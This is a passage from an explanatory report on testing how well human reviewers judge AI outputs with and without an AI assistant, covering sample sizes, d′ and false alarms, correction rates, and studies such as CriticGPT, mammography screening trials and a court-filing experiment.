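Giving a first answer can also affect the second, since people may defend a verdict they have already written down, or think harder about the advice. Shi and colleagues suggest that asking for a judgement before showing advice might make assistance work better. If it does, the assisted score from this design will be higher than in ordinary work, where reviewers see the advice straight away.

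The design is therefore good for studying how advice changes people's minds, but measuring unassisted accuracy requires separate sessions in which reviewers know from the start that they will get no help. A team could measure the difference for its own reviewers by running both kinds of session with comparable items.

### Running both conditions and the assistant alone

The two conditions should differ only in whether reviewers have the assistant. Instructions, background documents, pay and scoring should be the same, and reviewers should practise on items that don't appear in the test. If reviewers normally use ordinary tools such as compilers and search engines, they should have them in both conditions. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, though, which the tester has to block or count as assistance.

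The assistant then has to judge the same items by itself, and it must be the same system that the reviewers used. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the models that answered alone could search the web on two of the question sets, but the assistants that helped people could not, so assistant-alone accuracy on those questions partly measured a different tool. If the assistant lists possible problems but gives no verdict, the tester must decide in advance how serious a problem has to be for the item to count as rejected.

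A language model may also give different answers to the same question on different runs. The tester should therefore save and score the advice that each reviewer actually saw. Otherwise the tester can't calculate the correction rate properly, because a reviewer may have received good advice on an item that the assistant got wrong in a separate run.

In the court study, students judged whether the filings proved the date of the last payment and the claim was still in time. Unaided students were right 78% of the time, and students with the assistant were right 88% of the time. The assistant scored 87% on its own, which shows that students could have got almost all of the improvement by accepting every recommendation. But Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they weren't accepting everything.

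### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose unassisted accuracy was 70% and the organisation wants to know if it has fallen to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. This means that the test would detect a real fall of that size four times out of five, and would report a change one time in twenty if nothing had changed. The number of judgements for each period is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

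where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *p̄* is their average. With 0.70 and 0.60 this gives 356. Smaller changes require far more judgements, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. For a catch rate only the flawed outputs count, so the last column shows how many outputs reviewers would have to judge if 5% of them were flawed.

| Fall to detect | Judgements per period | Outputs per period for a catch rate |
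|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 93 | 1,860 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 | 7,120 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,377 | 27,540 |

Few organisations can pay people to review 7,120 outputs slowly and without help. If half the outputs in the test are flawed, 712 are enough, which is the strongest practical argument for seeded errors. The court study had 204 case reviews in each condition, but at most 32 of them involved a defect for any one requirement. Worledge and colleagues report that the apparent changes in catch rate for three of the requirements were due to one or two cases.

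These numbers assume that the judgements are independent, but judgements by one person tend to resemble each other, since some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer makes *m* judgements and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 36 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.75, so the test needs about 980 judgements from 28 reviewers instead of 356 from ten. At that correlation, ten reviewers would not be enough however many judgements they made, because their judgements would be equivalent to at most 200 independent ones, fewer than the 356 required.

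Testing the same people in both periods reduces this problem, because a reviewer who is always strict or always careless affects both scores. The result then applies mainly to those people. The choice of outputs causes a similar problem. If 20 reviewers all judge the same 18 outputs, the test produces 360 judgements but little evidence about other outputs.

Having reviewers judge the same items with and without the assistant can save a lot of work. Suppose reviewers judge 15% of items correctly only with the assistant and 5% correctly only without it, a net difference of 10 points. About 155 items judged twice, or 310 judgements, would be enough to detect that difference, compared with 712 judgements for two independent sets with accuracies of 70% and 60%. This saving is harder to get when comparing rounds than when comparing conditions within a round, because reviewers may remember items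 from an earlier round.

Scoring individual reviewers takes much more data than scoring a team. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. A test *k* times as long has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the original reliability, so reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projections and 0.9 about 390. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends pooling data and using a large library of representative threats. A developer that tests each reviewer on 30 items a year can estimate the team's performance, but it shouldn't rank or penalise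 anyone on the results.

### Repeating the test

Using the same items every time would keep the difficulty constant, but reviewers would remember them and developers might tune the assistant to them. If makers of radiology software want to reuse cases, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limiting how often each one is used, and retiring those that no longer represent current practice. It also recommends showing the software's developers only summary results and keeping a log of everyone who has had access to the data. These precautions would also suit AI review.

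The FDA recommends new readers for each study, which makes sense when the question is whether the software works. But an organisation that wants to know whether its own reviewers are losing their ability has to retest the same people, using new items. Drawing the items for every round from one collection keeps the difficulty similar on average. The share of flawed items, the time limit and the scoring rules should also stay the same. When the assistant changes, the organisation needs to repeat the assisted and assistant-alone parts immediately, but the unassisted part can wait for its normal date.

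Asking reviewers how well they are doing can't replace another round of testing. In the study by Barres and colleagues, people's estimates of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores and were 27 points too high on average.

### How the comparison can go wrong

Undeclared AI use in the unassisted condition is especially damaging because it can hide the decline the test is meant to find. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaws with the assistant, and their unassisted catch rate falls from 70% in the first test period to 60% in the second. If they secretly use the assistant for a third of their unassisted work in the second period, and not at all in the first, the recorded unassisted rate will be 70% both times. Shi and colleagues told raters not to use outside help on one of their eight question sets. The other instructions they checked had no explicit rule on web search, and they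 do not know how many raters used the internet.

The unassisted condition needs, at minimum, a clear rule against using AI. Supervised rooms and computers without access to AI tools are better, and they are practical for an organisation that employs its own reviewers. The tester can also include several items on which the assistant makes a distinctive mistake. If people in the unassisted condition make the same mistake in the same words, they probably had help.

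Stand-ins for the real reviewers can distort the result in either direction. The law students had less experience than court staff, but they had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case. Without the assistant, the students rejected 73% of the cases whose defects should have prevented a judgment, whereas the court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with such defects. The students' unassisted score is therefore a poor guide to the court's, and the assistant might help court staff more than it helped the students. Even volunteers from an organisation's own staff may be the people most confident of doing well, so it is better to select reviewers at random.

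Unequal time limits make it impossible to tell whether the assistant or the extra time improved the score. Equal limits can also bias the comparison, depending on how unfinished work is scored. In the court study, the website recorded any requirement that a student hadn't reached after 10 minutes as satisfied. Students without the assistant worked more slowly, so a rule like this could add more missed defects to their results than to those of students with it. Recording unfinished items separately avoids the problem. An organisation should also decide whether to measure what the assistant adds in the same amount of time, or how reviewers do in the time they would normally take, which may be shorter when they have help.

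Mistakes in data handling can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues combined several people's answers to each question by vote. On one set of questions, they found that old data had raised the unassisted group to about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the assisted groups. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the assistant appeared to do harm. On another set, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but only 0.08% of those in one assisted condition, which accounted for most of that assistant's apparent benefit. They corrected both errors before publishing. Counting the usable answers in each condition before comparing scores would reveal problems like these.

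Finally, a test can be too hard to reveal a loss of skill. In the study by Barres and colleagues, people working alone met every requirement on only 6.2% of their simulated workdays, partly because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than normal. A score that low has almost no room to fall. They met 39.6% of the individual requirements, so giving partial credit can leave room for scores to move in both directions. When reviewers give simple verdicts on a set in which half the items are flawed, guessing scores 50%, so reviewers who already score 52% can lose all their remaining ability with little change in their score.

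Very easy items are no better than very hard ones for tracking change. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections were enough only when screeners missed more than a tenth of the threats. A small pilot can identify items on which unassisted reviewers score between roughly 65% and 85%, and these should be used to track change. The test should still include the hardest outputs, but their scores should be reported separately.

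## Scoring catches and false alarms separately

Reviewers can raise their catch rate without getting better at finding flaws. Someone who used to reject code only when sure it was broken may start rejecting anything that looks slightly odd, which stops more bugs but also blocks more sound code. An assistant can have the same effect, because a list of possible problems gives the reviewer more reasons to object. A test that counts only catches would show an improvement in either case. Researchers can separate reviewers' ability from their willingness to flag by also measuring false alarms, but several well-known studies of AI assistance did not do this.

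### Sensitivity and the flagging threshold

Researchers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for radar and the study of perception. Applied to review, it assumes that a reviewer reads an output, becomes more or less suspicious of it, and flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed outputs cause more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold catches every flaw without producing false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch and false alarm rates.

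The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a reviewer separates the two groups, wherever the threshold is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who flags sound outputs as often as flawed ones has a d′ of 0, and d′ rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart.

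Suppose unaided reviewers catch 50% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs, and each of two assistants raises the catch rate to 70%. The last column shows the results when reviewers judge 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are flawed.

| Condition | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Correct flags out of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 25 of 120 (21%) |
| With assistant A | 70% | 22.4% | 1.28 | 35 of 248 (14%) |
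| With assistant B | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 35 of 130 (27%) |

Assistant A has only lowered the reviewers' threshold for flagging outputs. A manager could have got the same result by telling reviewers to flag anything they doubted. Assistant B has made them better at distinguishing flawed outputs from sound ones.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It matters a great deal to the people who follow up the flags, but it depends on how common flaws are. If half the outputs were flawed, the same three pairs of rates would give precisions of 83%, 76% and 88%. A test with many seeded errors will show a much higher precision than reviewers achieve in daily work, so an organisation should recalculate precision using its usual share of flaws.

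Overall accuracy can also hide how well a reviewer separates flawed outputs from sound ones. In the invented example near the start, the reviewer alone judged 86% of outputs correctly and the assistant alone only 77%. Their d′ values are 1.81 and 1.71, so the assistant was nearly as good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. Most of the accuracy gap came from the assistant flagging too freely, which its developer could probably fix by adjusting a setting. The reviewer and assistant together had a d′ of 2.43.

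A tester can also remove the threshold by showing reviewers two outputs, one flawed and one sound, and having them pick the flawed one. Reviewers who flag more readily gain no advantage, because they must pick exactly one output from each pair. In theory, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.28 would choose correctly in about 82% of pairs, and one with a d′ of 1.81 in about 90%.

The index assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed outputs as among sound ones. If that is wrong, d′ will shift a little when only the threshold has moved. Asking reviewers how confident they are lets the tester check this assumption, because each level of confidence serves as a separate threshold. The formula also gives no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite there. A common fix is to add half an item to the number of flags and one to the number of items before calculating each rate.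 If a catch requires naming the real flaw, a d′ of 0 no longer represents guessing, since guessers rarely name the right flaw. In that case, d′ is safer for comparing conditions than for describing performance in a single one.

Small tests also give very imprecise values. With 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs in each condition, the difference between 1.28 and 1.81 would fall just short of statistical significance. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 260 flawed and 260 sound outputs per condition, and more if a few reviewers made all the judgements.

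### CriticGPT: more bugs caught, more problems invented

The best-known experiment on critique models, OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, measured catches carefully but false alarms only in part. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT‑4 family and is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but the experiment is still useful for understanding what such a test can and cannot establish.

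The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and they could run it and consult reference manuals. In the assisted condition, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own.

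ChatGPT wrote the code, which contained either bugs that contractors had inserted or bugs that an earlier rater had detected. The contractors who inserted bugs had access to an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe than the detected ones and harder for people to find. Contractors then compared four reviews of the same code at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each review included the known bug, whether it left out any serious problem, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem.

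CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because contractors without help made fewer comments. With CriticGPT's help, contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported problems that didn't exist at a rate between those of people alone and the model alone.

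OpenAI said that people with CriticGPT outperform those without help 60% of the time. This figure comes from the comparisons on detected bugs, in which graders preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one 60.4% of the time. It measures graders' preferences, which are related to the catch rate but not the same.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They therefore built a search procedure that generates many candidate critiques and picks one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for length. Changing the bonus is much like moving a threshold. Contractors working with CriticGPT combined comprehensiveness with few spurious complaints better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the bonus, so they were removing false claims selectively rather than just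 shortening the list.

CriticGPT's effect on the human reviewers is harder to determine. Contractors who used it found more real problems than unaided ones but also invented more, which could mean they had better judgement, a lower threshold for reporting problems, or both. Calculating d′ would help to settle this, but it requires a false alarm rate, and the study could not measure how often contractors would reject sound code because every test item contained a bug. It did measure how many reviews included an invented problem, but this is not a false alarm rate because a single review can contain both an invented problem and a real one.

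A smaller experiment in the same paper used a task in which a change of threshold could not have helped. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques gave no statistically significant improvement, but this was a hard test for an early version of the critic, which wrote only one critique per solution and often could not spot the bugs itself.

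### Why the 24% and 6% figures are not a matched comparison

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

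How much the critiques helped people find serious problems depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged. The 24% covers only flagged answers, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers whether or not CriticGPT would have flagged them. If CriticGPT had flagged every answer, the critiques would have made people four times as likely to find a serious problem. If it had flagged a quarter of them, contractors would have confirmed a serious problem in 6% of the whole set, the same share that people found without help.

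Contractors in the first group had also just read an argument that the answer was bad, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. A matched test would give flagged answers to two random groups of contractors, one with the critique and one without, and check the disputed answers some other way. CriticGPT did point contractors to hundreds of problems that a first rater had missed, which is useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the result doesn't establish how much better the reviewers became.

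### The 2022 forerunner

CriticGPT built on an earlier OpenAI study of text summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list everything wrong with a summary. For half of the reviews, the screen also showed eight critiques from a model, and the reviewer could copy any of them into the list with a click. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that their human writers had deliberately included, so the researchers could check whether reviewers found it. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

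The researchers worried that reviewers were accepting whatever the model suggested, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every criticism. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Precision therefore hardly changed, which is good evidence against careless copying. But the number of invalid criticisms still rose, because reviewers made more criticisms overall. They made an average of 0.62 valid criticisms per summary without help and 0.96 with it, and at those levels of precision, invalid criticisms must have risen from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

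Help also made reviewers harsher on summaries that the model had written without any planted flaw. They criticised 78% of these with help and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The summaries may have deserved the extra criticism, but without reference verdicts on which ones were sound, nobody can tell how much of the increase was false alarms.

### Code and paper reviews: what more comments achieve

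Reviewers who write more comments do not always catch more problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted problems. The developers worked from scratch, with a review by GPT‑4, or with a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

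Developers reported an average of 11.8 problems per program with GPT‑4's review and 7.7 without it, but the median share of planted problems they found was 50% either way. The extra comments were mostly about less serious matters. GPT‑4's reviews had listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them found hardly any others. They concentrated on the lines GPT‑4 had commented on, whereas developers working alone looked in more varied places. Having GPT‑4's review didn't save time or make developers more confident.

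Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, which seems sensible on this evidence. But the experiment was small, and the margin of error on its main estimate is wide enough that GPT‑4's review might have moved a 50% catch rate to anywhere between about 33% and 67%. The experiment also gives no false alarm rate, because every program contained planted problems. In the third condition, developers kept nearly all the comments in the perfect review, but every comment was correct, so this doesn't show whether they would have rejected wrong ones.

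Today's tools are much better at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers alone on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. An agent running Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Counting only the top five comments prevents an agent from raising its score with a longer list. The agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged, so it would probably have caught some that the original human reviewers missed. On a large company's private code, which could not have been in the models' training data, performance was up to 25.5% lower.

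These are catch rates for the assistant alone, again measured only on changes with a known bug. A company deciding whether to adopt such a tool would also need to know how often the five comments contain a false claim. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) provides indirect evidence, reporting that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. But developers can decline a suggestion that is correct but unimportant, so the remaining 83.4% of AI suggestions are not necessarily false alarms.

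In science, experts have judged individual criticisms more directly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human referees and from three AI models working alone. The scientists rated as correct 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human referee, 79.1% of those by the worst, and between 81.9% and 86.2% of those by the AI models. The models were therefore wrong about twice as often as the best referee, but less often than the worst.

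The AI models' correct criticisms were more often significant than those of the human referees. Among GPT‑5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best referee's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made a point that no human referee had mentioned, and 81.8% of these were correct. An editor who used the models to help referees would get some valuable extra catches but also more false claims to check. The gap in correctness is uncertain because pairs of scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time.

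In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds of error without knowing how many flaws each paper contained. They pooled every flaw that human or AI reviewers had raised about 600 machine-learning papers and had an AI judge check each one against the paper. They then scored reviewers on the share of verified flaws they had found, and counted invented flaws separately. Some AI systems found more of the critical flaws than human reviewers did. The method misses flaws that no reviewer raised, and it relies on the AI judge to recognise false ones.

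Only the human reviewers' scores differed between accepted and rejected papers. But the conferences had used those same reviews to make their decisions, which gave the human scores an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence that the AI systems could list flaws but couldn't tell good papers from bad ones.

### Studies that measured both kinds of error

Medicine has better evidence, partly because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. In the 2000s, many American clinics adopted computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared results at seven facilities before and after they installed it. The catch rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase small enough to be due to chance, while the false alarm rate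 rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. These figures give a d′ of 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so the software had almost exactly the same effect as assistant A.

Newer systems have done better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

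The extra catches don't seem to be just harmless growths, which would have raised the catch rate much as reporting trivia can raise a code reviewer's score. With AI support, the catch rate was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Cancers found between screenings were also slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, although this difference could be due to chance.

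MASAI tested a whole screening process, including the AI's decisions about how many radiologists to use, so the trial doesn't show how much the marks helped any one radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study that comes closer to measuring this, in which single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in how many women they called back. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% while false positives fell by 32%.

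The court study cited earlier for its test design also measured both kinds of error. Worledge and colleagues grouped the legal requirements by how serious a failure would be. The table shows their results alongside those from mammography, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Reviewers and flaws | Catch rate, without → with help | False alarm rate, without → with help | d′, without → with help |
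|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, older software (Fenton and colleagues) | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 |
| Radiologists, MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | 73.8% → 80.5% | 1.5% → 1.5% | 2.81 → 3.03 |
| Law students, defects that should block a judgment | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| Law students, claims for too much money | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| Law students, defects the creditor could correct | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% | 1.6 → 2.1 |

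The law students' precision rose with the assistant on every requirement for which the files contained defects. For example, when unaided students rejected a file because of the debtor's address, they were right 34% of the time, and with the assistant they were right 57% of the time. The catch rate fell on only one requirement, by a single case. Students with the assistant also worked faster, so the extra accuracy did not come from extra time.

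The false alarm rates are more reliable than the catch rates because most files were sound. The rise from 73% to 82% in the third row represents one more catch, from 8 to 9 out of 11. The rise from 61% to 94% represents six more, but it is among the changes that depended on one or two cases, perhaps because several students reviewed the same file. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can reduce false alarms, but weaker evidence that this one increased catches.

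### When assistance adds false alarms

The effect on false alarms seems to depend heavily on whether the tool can provide evidence that an output is sound. Saunders and colleagues made their model produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, and a reviewer who sees eight possible faults has eight chances to accept a false one. The court assistant instead reported whether each requirement was satisfied and quoted the relevant passage. A student who could not find the date of a last payment in about 55 pages of documents might reasonably have concluded that it was missing, and a link to the right page would correct that mistake. This probably explains much of the drop in false alarms, since accuracy improved most on requirements that involved finding a fact in the documents.

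Reviewers also need to be able to check a claim with less effort than finding the problem themselves would have taken. CriticGPT's users deleted many of its comments, which kept their rate of invented problems below the model's own. A confident false claim is more likely to remain in the review if checking it takes specialist knowledge that the reviewer lacks. Some contractors in that study did not know the programming libraries involved, and they would have found it hard to dismiss an invented bug in an unfamiliar library.

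Assistance has more room to reduce false alarms when unaided reviewers raise many of them. The law students had wrongly rejected up to 31% of sound files. The Swedish radiologists had wrongly recalled only 1.5% of healthy women, so the best realistic outcome was that AI support would not raise that rate.

A developer can also set a tool's threshold so that it reports only its most confident findings, in which case it will add fewer false alarms and fewer catches. Yang and colleagues' limit of five comments has a similar effect, and an organisation can impose such a limit on any critique model. The organisation should then test the tool with the limit reviewers will have in practice, since changing the limit can change both rates.

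None of this shows what happens on the particular items where the assistant is wrong, which is what the correction rate measures.

### What each kind of error costs

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example with 1,000 outputs, assistant A prevents 10 missed flaws and causes about 118 extra false alarms. It is an improvement only if a missed flaw does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. Assistant B prevents the same 10 misses without any extra false alarms, so it helps regardless of how the two harms compare, as long as the tool is cheap enough.

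The same reasoning gives a rule for individual outputs. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a miss does harm *M*, a reviewer should flag an output when the probability that it is flawed is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). When a miss is 12 times as harmful, the reviewer should flag anything with more than about an 8% chance of being flawed. Most of those flags will be wrong, which may be acceptable when the possible flaw is a serious security hole but would waste everyone's time when it is a matter of coding style.

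In code review, a false alarm mostly wastes attention. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of software that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared once the team collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen and showed them in full only to the code's author. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews. Neither source measured false alarms, but both suggest that even useful comments take up reviewers' time and attention.

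When reviewers' verdicts train a model, a missed flaw rewards a bad answer and a false alarm penalises a good one. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two errors would produce the best model, because finding out would have required collecting data and training separately at every setting. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. Random false alarms partly cancel out over many answers, but a critic that repeatedly objects to the same harmless habit could train the model to drop it.

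In breast screening, a missed cancer can lead to later and less effective treatment. A false alarm can lead to weeks of anxiety and an unnecessary invasive procedure, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Even a false alarm rate of 1.5% produces about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, more than twice the number of cancers that AI-supported screening found per 1,000 women in MASAI.

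Missed flaws and false alarms often harm different people. If a court overlooks a defect, a debtor may lose wages to a claim that should have failed, whereas a wrongful rejection usually wastes some of the creditor's and the court's time. If a software company misses a bug, its users suffer, but its engineers deal with every false alarm. A company that sets the threshold based on its engineers' complaints will probably miss more flaws than its users would want.

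## How a rising assisted score can hide weaker human judgement

Even when an organisation measures both catches and false alarms, the results reflect the combined performance of the reviewer and the assistant. If assisted accuracy climbs from 75% to 90% over two years, the reviewers may have become better judges, or they may have become worse judges who accept nearly everything a much better assistant proposes. To find out which, the organisation has to score its reviewers separately on the items where the assistant was right and the items where it was wrong.

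### Splitting the assisted score

Three numbers determine assisted accuracy:

assisted accuracy = *a* · *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *q*₀

Here *a* is assistant-alone accuracy, *q*₁ is the reviewers' accuracy on items where the assistant is right, and *q*₀, the correction rate, is their accuracy on items where it is wrong. The equation holds however reviewers reach their judgements, because every item belongs to one of these two groups and overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

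When reviewers give pass-or-fail verdicts, *q*₁ is how often they accept good advice and *q*₀ is how often they overrule bad advice. A reviewer who accepted all advice would have a *q*₁ of 100% and a *q*₀ of zero, and would score exactly *a*. Reviewers improve on the assistant only if they correct more errors than they add, so (1 − *a*) · *q*₀ must be larger than *a* · (1 − *q*₁).

An assistant can be wrong by missing a flaw or by flagging a sound output, and reviewers may be much better at correcting one kind of error than the other. In the invented example with 100 outputs, the assistant missed 3 flaws and raised 20 false alarms. If the reviewers made no new mistakes, they corrected one of the missed flaws and ten of the false alarms. Their overall correction rate was then 11 out of 23, or 48%, but their rate for missed flaws was only one in three. An organisation with enough data should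 calculate the two rates separately, since a missed flaw usually does more harm.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The last column shows what would happen if the later team kept its habits and unaided ability but received unfamiliar work on which the assistant was only as accurate as it was at the start.

| | Start | Two years later | Later, on unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|---|
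| Assistant-alone accuracy (*a*) | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the assistant is right (*q*₁) | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Correction rate (*q*₀) | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Assisted accuracy | 75% | 90% | 71% |
| Unassisted accuracy | 70% | 55% | 55% |

At the start, assisted accuracy is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75. Two years later it is 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.90.

On ordinary work, the later arrangement is better, with reviewers giving the wrong verdict on about 10% of items, compared with 25% before. If an organisation saw unassisted accuracy fall to 55% and took the assistant away, it would make its reviews much less accurate.

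The improvement came mostly from the assistant, though. If the reviewers had kept their original *q*₁ and *q*₀, the better assistant would have raised the score from 75% to 86%. Their greater readiness to accept good advice would have raised it further to 92.4%, but the fall in their correction rate brought it down to 90%. The correction rate fell by three quarters, yet this lowered the score by only 2.4 points. The better the assistant is, the less a falling correction rate affects the score, because the assistant makes fewer errors for reviewers to correct.

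The reviewers also went from raising the assistant's score to lowering it. At the start they corrected the assistant on 12% of all items and wrongly overruled it on 7%, which added five points to its score. Two years later they corrected it on 0.8% and wrongly overruled it on 2.8%, which took away two points. The organisation would now get more verdicts right by accepting everything the assistant said, but it would discover this only if it measured the assistant's accuracy without reviewers.

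On unfamiliar work, such as code in a new programming language, assisted accuracy drops to 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.10, or about 71%. That is lower than the 75% the team started with, even though the assistant is no worse than it was then. With these numbers, the later habits produce higher accuracy than the earlier ones only when the assistant is right on more than about 81% of items.

An assistant's accuracy could realistically drop on new material. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested, for instance, did worse on a company's private code than on open-source projects. It is less certain that human reviewers would keep deferring, because they might notice the assistant making more mistakes and start to check its verdicts properly. But people who are right 55% of the time on pass-or-fail verdicts may be hardly better than guessing, so noticing the problem would not help them much.

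### Accepting more advice without judging it better

*q*₁ and *q*₀ often move in opposite directions, because someone who accepts more advice will accept more of both the good and the bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the range of accuracies people could reach with AI advice is widest when the share of recommendations they follow equals the AI's accuracy. Above that share, the range narrows, until it contains only the AI's own accuracy when they follow all of the advice. If the verdicts in the worked example are pass-or-fail, reviewers follow 81% of the advice at the start and 96% later. When they overrule only 4% of verdicts, their assisted score cannot differ from the assistant's by more than about four points, however good or bad their judgement is.

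*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. One interface combined the advice into a single recommendation, and another broke it down by type of data and explained it. With the combined version, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overruled incorrect advice 43.8% of the time. With the more detailed version, those rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. If each overruling of incorrect advice produced the right answer, overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% with the detailed version, even though the rate at which people overruled incorrect advice fell by eight points.

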